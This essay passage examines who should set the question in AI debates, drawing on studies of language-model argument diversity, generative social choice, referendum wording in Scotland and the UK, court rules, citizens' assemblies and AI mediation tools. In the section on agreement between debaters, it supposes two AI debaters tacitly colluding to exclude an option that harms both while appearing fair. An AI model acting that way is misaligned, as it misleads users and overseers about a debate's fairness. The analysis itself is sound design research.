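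This comparison is a little unfair to the models because newspaper editors choose contributors who will disagree, whereas each model just gave its own answer. An AI setting the question would be told to look for different answers. Kim and colleagues also tested this by telling each model to write as many essays as there had been human writers, with central claims as varied as possible. The share of unique arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. But a typical model still recovered only about half of the distinct human arguments, from 50% for Claude to 55% for Gemini.

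Pooling the answers of all five models raised the figure to 73.9%. The pool contained 98.1% of the arguments that more than one writer had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made. So a company that asks only its own model for positions should expect to miss many, and asking its competitors' models too would help considerably. The arguments still missing will mostly be unusual ones, which a user is also least likely to think of.

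When asked for variety, the models supported the proposition in 49.6% of their essays on the two-sided questions, almost exactly the human share of 49.7%. An AI therefore seems better at balancing two known sides than at finding a third side.

Kim and colleagues counted main arguments, not positions in a debate. Two people who want a charge on cars, one to pay for buses and the other to clean the air, hold the same position, but the study might count them as making different arguments. The share of missing policies could therefore be smaller than the share of missing arguments. The study also measured variety and not quality, so an unusual argument may be a bad one. Many of the models' arguments had no human counterpart, so a long list from an AI will contain some positions that hardly anyone holds.

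Someone then has to choose two positions from the list, and a second AI might favor the common ones. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including models trained on human preferences, and all six tended to rate essays with common arguments above essays with unique ones. If asked to pick the two "best" sides, such an evaluator would probably discard the rare positions that the first model found.

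### A list of positions with a guarantee

An AI could instead start from what people think. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, designed a procedure that turns many people's written opinions into a short list of statements, which they call a slate. A language model predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and writes new statements that a given group would rate highly.

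With *n* people and *k* places on the slate, each statement should represent about *n*/*k* people. The procedure selects the statement that can best satisfy a group of that size, adds it to the slate, sets aside the people it represents, and repeats with the remaining people.

Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. It must be possible to match every person to one statement on the slate, with about *n*/*k* people to each, so that no group has the following complaint:

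- the group contains at least *n*/*k* people;
- some other statement exists that every one of them would rate at level *θ* or higher;
- every one of them rates their own matched statement below *θ*.

The idea is attractive for finding excluded options because the "other statement" can be any statement, including one that nobody has written yet.

In the example of the hundred residents, 40 most want a ban, 35 a charge and 25 no change. If each gives the top rating only to a statement of their favourite policy, a slate of four must include all three policies, because any 25 like-minded people are guaranteed a place. With three places, a group needs 34 people, so "no change" loses its guarantee. With two places, as in an ordinary debate, a group needs 50, so none of the three policies is guaranteed a place. The method is therefore better suited to drawing up a longer list than to choosing the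 final pair.

The proof assumes that the model does both jobs perfectly. To test the predictions, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion and had each rate five statements. GPT-4o then predicted each rating from the person's other answers. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time.

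In tests on random groups of four people, the least satisfied member would have rated the model's statement above all four members' own statements in 61.1% of cases. When the model made four attempts, the best one achieved this in 79.0% of cases. These figures rest on the model's own predictions of people's opinions, so errors in those predictions could make its writing look better than it is.

On abortion, the full procedure did only slightly better than a single request to GPT-4o. The procedure produced five statements, which a fresh sample of 100 US residents rated. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement, and 84 of the 100 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o instead read all the opinions and wrote five statements in one go, 78 people said the same of those statements.

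Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) dropped the assumption of a perfect model in a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, and proved that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model gets worse. For example, if the model finds statements with only 80% of the best possible support, a group has to be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large to be sure of representation. With four places on the slate, a group would then need 32 residents instead of 25 to have a claim, and "no change" would lose its guaranteed place again.

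They also tested their method on drug reviews and on suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. For Bowling Green, 5% of the alternative statements they sampled gave a large enough group grounds for complaint, compared with 13% when GPT-4o wrote the list in one go. In the hardest of the drug-review tests, the figures were 19% for their method and 65% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also stood in for the reviewers and residents, so no real user rated these lists.

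Proportional representation is also a strange goal for a debate. Three of the five statements in the abortion slate clearly favoured abortion rights, which roughly matches US opinion, but three debaters with similar views would bore the reader. Boehmer and colleagues argue that if nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a list that gives both opinions equal space could mislead, yet a two-sided debate gives them equal space. Popularity is also the wrong test for a factual question. If few people suspect that low oxygen killed the fish, a representative list might leave out the true cause.

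Time is another obstacle. Participants in the abortion study spent a median of 26 minutes writing, and a resident who wants a debate this evening cannot wait for a hundred neighbours to do the same. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses simulated people instead, which would be much faster. But if the simulations draw on the same narrow range of arguments that Kim and colleagues found, the list could represent a population that lacks many of the opinions real people hold.

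A city or a large service could still use the method on questions that come up often. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on one another's statements as well as the model's, and that the organisers adopt the slate only if none of the participants' own statements reveals an overlooked group. This would detect that a model had dropped the charge, provided that at least one participant had proposed it.

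### An agreement between the debaters

The two debaters could agree on the wording of the proposition before they start. Each has a reason to reject a phrase that helps the other, so one of them would probably reject "give its centre back to pedestrians". They might also agree on whether "cars" includes taxis.

A simple way to reach agreement is to have one AI write the proposition and the other choose its side, just as one child cuts a cake and the other picks a piece. Suppose the side supporting a proposition would win 70% of the time. The second AI will take that side and leave the writer with a 30% chance, so the writer does best with a proposition that gives each side an even chance.

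This rule protects the debaters from each other but does less for the user, because both debaters could accept a question that nobody needs answered. An AI following the rule would avoid any question with a clear answer, or reword it until the answer was unclear. After laboratories had found pesticide in nearly all the dead fish, for example, the AI would avoid "Did pesticide kill them?" and choose a question with more evenly matched sides, such as whether pesticide killed more than 97% of them.

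The debaters' agreement on a proposition gives the least protection to an option the proposition leaves out. Suppose again that the charge would beat both the ban and no change. If one AI is told to defend the ban and the other to defend no change, each would do worse if the charge entered the debate, so both have a reason to accept a proposition that excludes it. Their agreement would look like evidence that the pair was fair, even though no debater was there to object on behalf of the charge.

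Even debaters without such a motive may overlook the same things. Using models from two companies reduces this risk less than one might hope, since models from five companies gave nearly identical answers in the cleanliness debate. Researchers supplied the statements the debaters defended in the experiments with human judges, so there is little direct evidence on how well AIs would negotiate a proposition.

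### Dividing the job

The four candidates have different weaknesses, as the table shows.

| Writer | Fits the user's decision? | Removes the user's slant? | Free of the company's interests? | Finds missing options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Company | Often not | Yes, if it tests its wording | No | If it looks for them |
| Separate AI | If it sees the user's request | Partly | Only if the company does not control it | Some, and more with several models |
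| Debaters by agreement | Not necessarily | Partly | Only if the company does not control them | Only if a debater gains from it |

A service can therefore split the work. The user types a question, an AI rewrites it, and the page shows both. The resident worried about shops might see: "You asked: Is the car ban killing local shops? Suggested debate: Would a car ban do the city centre more good than harm?" The user can compare the two versions and choose either one, which also guards against a company slanting the question when it is rewritten.

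Microsoft's Bing search engine has done something similar without displaying the choice. Leung and Urminsky noticed that its AI version turned the search "nuclear energy is good" into one for the pros and cons of nuclear energy. It did this inconsistently, and people who used it to look up caffeine still ended up with beliefs that matched the slant of their search.

The default matters because many users will accept whatever proposition the page shows them. In another of Leung and Urminsky's studies, 84% of 101 people said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button, but fewer might actually press it. The researchers' results suggest making the broader version the default. They also tried alternating results for the person's own search with results for a balanced one. This mixture shifted people's beliefs compared with seeing only their own results, and people found it just as useful.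 AIs could do the same in a debate by arguing the broader proposition and reserving one exchange for the question about shops.

Rewriting a user's question can go wrong when they meant exactly what they typed. A resident who asks "Should the ban start at 7 or at 9 in the morning?" may have already settled whether to have a ban, and debating that would waste their time. Broadening a question can also bring in misinformation that the narrow version would have avoided. The user should be able to keep the original wording with one click.

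Below the two versions, the service could list five or six one-line positions, drawn from several companies' models, and let the user pick two or add another. The debaters could object to the wording before the debate begins. Most of this would take the software a few seconds and the user perhaps half a minute. The company would keep a public record of each change, without the user's name, so that outsiders could check whether its rewrites tend to favor one side.

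How much say the user should have also depends on who else will read the debate. If the user is the only reader, insisting on a particular question harms nobody else. But if thousands of people will read the debate and the service will publish their votes, the first person to type a question should not set the wording for everyone. The company or an outside body then has a better claim to the final decision.

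## How do referendums, courts and citizens' assemblies decide who sets the question?

Referendums, courts and citizens' assemblies all have rules for who may set a question. They divide the work differently, and some of their rules would suit an AI debate better than others.

### Testing the Scottish question

A referendum resembles a debate that ends in a vote, because voters must accept or reject a sentence that somebody else wrote. In the UK, the government usually proposes the question in a bill, the independent Electoral Commission checks it, and Parliament settles the wording. Under the *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000*, the Commission must publish its views on the question's "intelligibility" soon after the bill appears, so that Parliament can consider them. McEwen explains in *A Question of Fairness?* that the Commission reads this word broadly, to mean that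 a question should be short, neutral, easy to understand and unambiguous.

In 2012, the Scottish National Party, which governed Scotland and supported independence, wanted to ask voters "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Commission hired the polling company Ipsos to test the question. Within a month, Ipsos interviewed 203 people individually and held ten focus groups with 62 participants, according to its report *Referendum on Scottish Independence*.

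Nearly everyone understood the question and could answer it as they intended. But many participants, including supporters of independence, thought the phrase "Do you agree" would lead people towards "yes". Ashcroft (2013), in *Electoral Commission rejects SNP’s biased referendum question*, quotes a voter who felt that saying no "goes against the grain with that word". Participants expected the phrase to sway only people who were very undecided or "easily led". Ipsos still recommended the plainer "Should Scotland be an independent country?". The Scottish Government and both campaigns accepted it immediately.

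A debate service could usefully copy the interviews. An experiment that compares votes under two wordings can show that the votes differ, but not that half the readers thought "cars" included taxis. The service should also interview people on both sides, because a complaint about bias is more convincing when it comes from someone the bias would help.

The Commission tested the question's wording, but it did not choose the topic or the possible answers. The UK and Scottish governments had already agreed in October 2012 that the ballot would have one question with two answers. Voters who wanted a more powerful Scottish Parliament within the UK therefore could not vote for that option, and testing the wording could not have added it.

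McEwen adds that no wording could have made the question unambiguous, because the meaning of independence depended on negotiations that would follow a "yes". The Commission therefore asked both governments to explain what would happen after either result. UK ministers refused to negotiate before the vote, so a full answer was impossible. A debate service has an easier task when the policy has a written plan. It could state under each side what that choice would mean for taxis, deliveries and disabled drivers, and require both debaters to stick to that description.

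### From yes/no to remain/leave

The UK government's 2015 bill for a referendum on European Union membership proposed the question "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "Yes" and "No". The research agency GfK tested the question in 89 interviews and five focus groups. People understood it easily, but some participants and campaigners thought it was biased because it mentioned only remaining and made "Yes" the answer for the status quo.

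The Electoral Commission (2015) worried that people who wanted to leave would doubt the result if the country voted to stay, though it did not think the question was significantly leading. It recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the end of the question and replacing the answers "Yes" and "No" with "Remain" and "Leave". The government agreed.

The change from a yes/no question was unusual. In *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions*, Renwick and Hazell counted 264 referendums in independent democracies since 1990, and all but six used a yes/no question. They thought the new wording was fair to a voter in the polling station but perhaps not to the campaigns. "Leave" works as a slogan, and two campaign groups already had it in their names, while the main group on the other side was called Britain Stronger in Europe. AI debaters would presumably also borrow words from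 the proposition, so a company that tests a wording should read the debates that wording produces as well as count the votes.

Renwick and Hazell also noticed a weakness in the consultation. Many members of the public sent the Commission comments resembling the official submission of UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave. Labour, which favoured staying, made no submission. The Commission said it took account of the similar comments but did not treat them as representative of the public. A debate service that invites complaints about its questions would face the same problem, since one organised group could send thousands. The service could judge complaints by their reasons instead of their number, and ask an AI to argue for the existing wording if nobody else does.

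Naming both answers in the question is easy, and a debate service could do it today. But it leaves out options when the two answers don't cover every possibility. A country either remains a member of the European Union or leaves, so adding "or leave" to the referendum question excluded nothing. "Should the city ban cars from its centre or leave the streets as they are?" sounds more balanced than the question about the ban alone, but it still excludes the charge on drivers. The EU question also didn't distinguish between ways of leaving, which ranged from staying in the single market to leaving without a deal.

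### How many votes does the wording move?

Ashcroft, a Conservative peer who commissions polls, had tested three wordings a year before the Commission rejected the SNP's wording. Support for independence was 41% with "Do you agree", 39% with "Do you agree or disagree", and 33% when the question was whether Scotland should become independent or remain part of the United Kingdom. Ashcroft's article gives no sample sizes. Even with a thousand people per wording, a two-point difference could easily be chance, but an eight-point difference would be unlikely to be.

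*Would the Scots vote for independence?* reports a later experiment, in which Ford, Johns and Garry randomly assigned one of three questions to each of 2,837 Scottish respondents in May and June 2021. Support for independence was above 50% with "Do you agree" and below its 2014 share of 44.7% with "remain in the United Kingdom or leave". "Should Scotland be an independent country?" produced a result in between. The gap between the highest and lowest results was therefore more than five points, though it was only just statistically significant.

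"Remain" and "leave" also had a special meaning in Scotland by then, because many supporters of independence had voted to remain in the EU and may have disliked voting for anything called "leave". So the experiment probably doesn't show how far a remain/leave format would move opinion about cars. Ford and colleagues warn that such experiments show the direction of an effect better than its size, because voters in a real referendum would have had months to think. But their respondents had been hearing arguments about independence for a decade, and some still seemed to respond to the wording.

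The political scientist Matt Qvortrup says in the BBC's *Scottish independence* that wording "extremely rarely" affects a referendum's outcome. In 1980, Quebec's government used focus groups to find the question most likely to produce a "yes" to independence, and lost by 60 to 40. It used the word "agree" again in 1995 and lost again. Favourable wording was not enough to win either referendum, but it may have won some votes.

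Qvortrup's reason is that people make up their minds during a long campaign, before they see the ballot paper. He makes an exception for Switzerland and many American states, where people vote on several questions in one day and may not have seen some of them before. A user who opens an AI debate on an unfamiliar subject is more like those voters, so the reassuring record of big national referendums is weak evidence about debates on obscure questions.

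In *How much does the referendum question matter?*, Murray argues that testing a referendum question can show whether people perceive it as neutral, but not whether it is. A large survey could measure how much the answers change with the wording, but nobody could say which version came closest to the "real" level of support, because the only way to find out is to ask another question.

Murray is right that no wording can serve as the standard for all the others, but a company can still learn from how the results differ between wordings. If 51% support a car ban under one fair wording and 44% under another, the company has no good reason to announce a winner. Unlike a government, which has to print one ballot paper, it can show different users different wordings and publish all the results, much as a polarity-pair test does with "should" and "should not".

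### Courts that decide only what the parties ask

In American courts, the lawyers for each side choose which legal issues to raise, and the court decides those issues. Courts call this the principle of party presentation. It comes closer than a referendum does to letting the debaters set the question.

*United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), a US Supreme Court case, shows what happens when a court breaks the rule. Evelyn Sineneng-Smith ran an immigration consulting firm in California and took more than $3.3 million from clients for applications that she knew could not get them lawful residence. A jury convicted her under a law against encouraging people to stay in the country illegally. On appeal, her lawyers argued that the law did not cover her conduct, or that the Constitution protected it.

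The appeals court instead invited three outside organisations to discuss whether the law was "overbroad", meaning that it banned too much protected speech by other people, such as a grandmother urging her grandchild to stay. Sineneng-Smith had never raised this issue. The court gave the organisations 20 minutes to argue and her lawyer 10, then struck the law down as overbroad.

All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the appeals court had abused its discretion, and they sent the case back to be decided on the issues the parties had raised. The Court has enforced the rule since. In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), it reversed an appeals court that had ordered a new trial for a convicted murderer on a ground he never raised and the state never had a chance to answer. In May, the US Supreme Court (2026) found that the same appeals court had broken the rule again, in a case about restrictions on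 immigration judges' speech.

The chance to answer matters in an AI debate too. Suppose two AIs argue about a car ban, and the model that summarises the debate decides against the ban because of a tax law that neither debater mentioned or had a chance to answer. A service could forbid the summariser from deciding on new grounds and require it to send any important new point back to both debaters for a reply.

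The reason for party control applies less well to AI debates. American courts assume that people with competent lawyers know what is best for them. Sineneng-Smith had her liberty at stake and good reason to choose her strongest arguments. An AI debater has no such interest in a city's streets, and a rule that gives it control of the issues would protect only its chance of winning. The user has something at stake, so the principle supports letting users choose the question more than it supports letting debaters choose it.

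Most users also have no lawyer. American courts make allowances for people who represent themselves, and may recast a mislabelled request to match what the person is really asking for. Rewriting a user's loaded question is similar help. The Supreme Court calls the principle "supple, not ironclad" and lets judges take modest initiative, such as correcting an obvious error in counting a deadline. It has also asked for extra arguments on whether it could decide a case on narrower grounds.

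The drawback of party control is that both parties may ignore people who are not in court. The appeals court was worried about those people. Another defendant later raised the overbreadth question, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the law. In an AI debate, an option that suits neither debater might never be raised.

### Judges who lead the inquiry

German judges do more to shape a case than American judges do. The Supreme Court's opinion quotes a 1960 comparison of the two systems that describes the German judge as "of paternalistic bent" and German lawyers as less combative than American ones. In a German civil case, the parties still decide what to claim, but the judge must point out gaps and unclear points in their arguments. In a German criminal trial, the judges must look into relevant facts even if neither side brings them up.

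An AI moderator could do the same in a debate. After the opening statements on the car ban, it might ask both debaters to compare the ban with a charge on drivers. The main advantage over letting the debaters choose the issues is that the moderator can ask this even if neither of them would raise it.

In a judge-led system, the judge may form a theory early and direct the inquiry towards it. A debate service can reduce this risk more easily than a court, because the user gives the verdict and the moderator needs no vote. The moderator can still steer the user by asking one side harder questions. If the company also builds the moderator, this arrangement does little to limit the influence of the company's own interests. Publishing the moderator's questions and letting each debater briefly object to them would at least make the steering visible.

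### Citizens who choose topics for other citizens

In a citizens' assembly, members of the public chosen by lot study an issue and make recommendations. A government usually chooses the issue. Belgium's German-speaking region, often called East Belgium, gave that choice to citizens in 2019. A permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, each serving 18 months, chooses topics. Residents can propose a topic to the Council if 100 people support it. For each topic the Council chooses, a separate Citizens' Assembly of up to 50 people makes recommendations, which the region's parliament must discuss and answer.

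This arrangement addresses the choice of topics, which better wording cannot fix. A debate service could ask a few dozen randomly chosen users to pick next month's subjects, and replace the group regularly. The company would then find it harder to fill the site with subjects that suit its business. The users on the panel would have their own preferences, but the panel would be hard for anyone to control because its members are chosen at random and soon leave.

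However, the Council's output would be too vague for a debate. The first assembly considered how to improve care for patients and staff, and its members could answer in their own words, but an AI debate on the same topic would need a proposition and two sides. The members also had weeks to hear experts and talk to each other, so they could discover halfway through that the topic needed redefining, which a user who reads for five minutes seldom does.

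In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) distinguish between methods of public consultation. Ordinary polls collect instinctive opinions on fixed options. Deliberative polls let a representative sample learn about an issue and discuss it first, so the opinions are more considered, but the organisers still fix the options. A two-sided AI debate belongs with deliberative polls in this scheme, because it gives people more to consider but adds no options. Revel and Pénigaud point out that most policy problems have no fixed set of solutions, and favour tools that start from what people write.

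### Statements that the participants write

In Polis, an online consultation tool, participants write short statements about a topic and vote on each other's. The software groups people who voted alike and highlights statements that people from different groups support.

The table gives an invented result for a consultation about the city centre, with the share of each group that agrees.

| Statement | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
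|---|---|---|---|
| The city should ban cars from its centre | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| The city should charge drivers to enter | 45% | 90% | 15% |
| The city should leave the streets as they are | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| The city should repair the pavements | 90% | 85% | 90% |

The software would highlight pavement repairs, which all three groups want. Knowing that would be useful to a council, but pavement repairs would make a dull debate. A debate service should look at the other three rows, which divide the groups. Those rows also show that a debate between any two of their policies would leave one group's favourite undefended. The participants had written down the missing option themselves, so no expert had to notice it.

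Somebody still chooses the topic of a Polis consultation, and somebody moderates the statements, which Polis's founder calls labour-intensive. The list of statements is also limited to what participants thought of. Because people vote on separate statements, the tool records little of their reasoning (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*). An AI debate is good at supplying reasoning, so a service could use a Polis consultation to choose the sides and have AIs argue for them.

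### The Habermas Machine and its successor

Tessler and colleagues discuss these problems through the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that several of them presented in 2024. Researchers supplied a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and up to five people each wrote a paragraph in reply. One language model drafted possible group statements, a second predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picked the predicted favourite. The participants criticised a winning draft, and the system revised it. People endorsed the Habermas Machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups ended less divided than they began.

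Participants answered a fixed question in their own words. Someone who thought 16-year-olds should vote only in local elections could write that, and the group statement could include it. A user choosing between two AIs cannot add such a condition.

An option can still be left out at a later stage, because the voting rule can only pick a statement that the first model has drafted. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that participants might not feel well represented by the drafts even if the votes are counted fairly. The 2024 system prevented duplicate drafts but had no special mechanism to make the drafts diverse. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the drafts should proportionally reflect the range of opinion in the group, and that researchers need better ways to measure whether they do.

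*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name, where each user has an AI agent that interviews them and then takes part in discussions on their behalf. Any agent that finds an important position missing can add a statement, and all the agents rank the resulting statements.

Low and colleagues compared ten methods on ten discussions and found no sign that letting agents both write and rank statements did harm, even though such agents could push their own statements at the group's expense. Two AI judges decided whether each method's statement represented the agents' users better than one written by a single model. The website's own method won 62% of these comparisons according to one judge and 93% according to the other. When a central model wrote a varied set of statements and the agents only ranked them, the figures were 24% and 36%. The result gives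 some support to letting participants write the options, but ten discussions are few, no human judged the statements, and the agents had contributed theirs over weeks while the central model wrote its set at once.

The website's other results are less encouraging. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents had written without consulting their users about the topic began with the same phrase. Agents this similar are poor at detecting what is missing. Users can correct what their agent wrote, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the website's own agents did. Probably few users of AI debates would correct a bad proposition either.

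Much of the recent work on AI in public deliberation barely covers who sets the agenda. But Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that a system violates people's autonomy if it limits the actions available to them without their knowledge. By that standard, a debate that leaves out the charge on drivers without telling the user is worse than one with the same two sides and a note about the omission. The principle is practical because it doesn't require a service to debate every option.

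### Twelve weeks or a few seconds

The main obstacle to copying the Electoral Commission is the time it takes, since a debate user expects the first argument within seconds. In the Scottish Parliament's *Stage 1 report on the Referendums (Scotland) Bill* (2019), the Commission said that assessing a question takes about 12 weeks, including eight for research with the public. It said it would always need about that long, though it might save a week or two if a contractor were ready to start.

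Common questions could be tested in advance. The Scottish government and the Commission have already disagreed about how long such a test stays valid. The government wanted to reuse the 2014 question without a new assessment, because pollsters had used it more than 200 times and voters knew it. The Commission replied that the context can change even when the wording doesn't, and several academics agreed. One of them, Chris Carman, thought a familiar question might need only a shorter check.

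The *Referendums (Scotland) Act 2020* puts an expiry date on the Electoral Commission's assessment of a referendum question. Ministers need not consult the Commission again if it has assessed the question during the same session of parliament, which normally lasts five years. Parliament can let an assessment from the previous session count, but ministers must first consult the Commission and publish their reasons. A debate service could also give each tested proposition an expiry date, though five years would be too long for many of them. For example, "The city should ban cars from its centre" needs a new check as soon as the city announces a ban.

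Testing even a modest stock of 300 propositions on the scale of the Scottish test would be too expensive, because it would take about 80,000 participants. Interviewing ten people per proposition would take 3,000 interviews. Ten are enough to catch common misunderstandings. If one user in five misreads a word, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will misread it. The chance falls to 40% if only one user in twenty misreads it. The service could then show its users different wordings to measure how the wording affects votes.

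A stock of tested questions does nothing for the resident who asks about one street near one clinic. No one else may ever read that debate, so the service cannot compare wordings on a crowd. It could apply a published standard instead, with software checking each new proposition in a second or two. The Commission publishes guidelines too, and defines a neutral question as one that neither encourages voters to favour one answer nor misleads them. That definition leaves much to judgment. A debate standard could add requirements that any reader can verify:

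- the page names both sides in equally plain words;
- it states what a "no" would mean in practice;
- it lists serious answers that the debate leaves out;
- it records who wrote the proposition and who changed it.

Only the third of these needs expert judgment.

Outsiders could also audit the questions afterwards. If reviewers drew 400 debates at random and found 20 with a badly set question, they could estimate that about 5% of all the service's debates had one, give or take two percentage points. The audit would come too late for people who had already read those debates, unless the service wrote to them. But the company and the public could still use it to see whether the quick checks were working, and a drop in quality after a software update would show up in the next sample.

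An auditor would need some power over the company. The Electoral Commission's advice is not binding, and the Commission told the Scottish Parliament that it would be disappointed if members ignored the advice but would respect their decision. That is reasonable towards an elected parliament, but a company has no voters to answer to. If it wants to keep a question that its auditor has rejected, it should at least have to publish the auditor's objection next to the debate.
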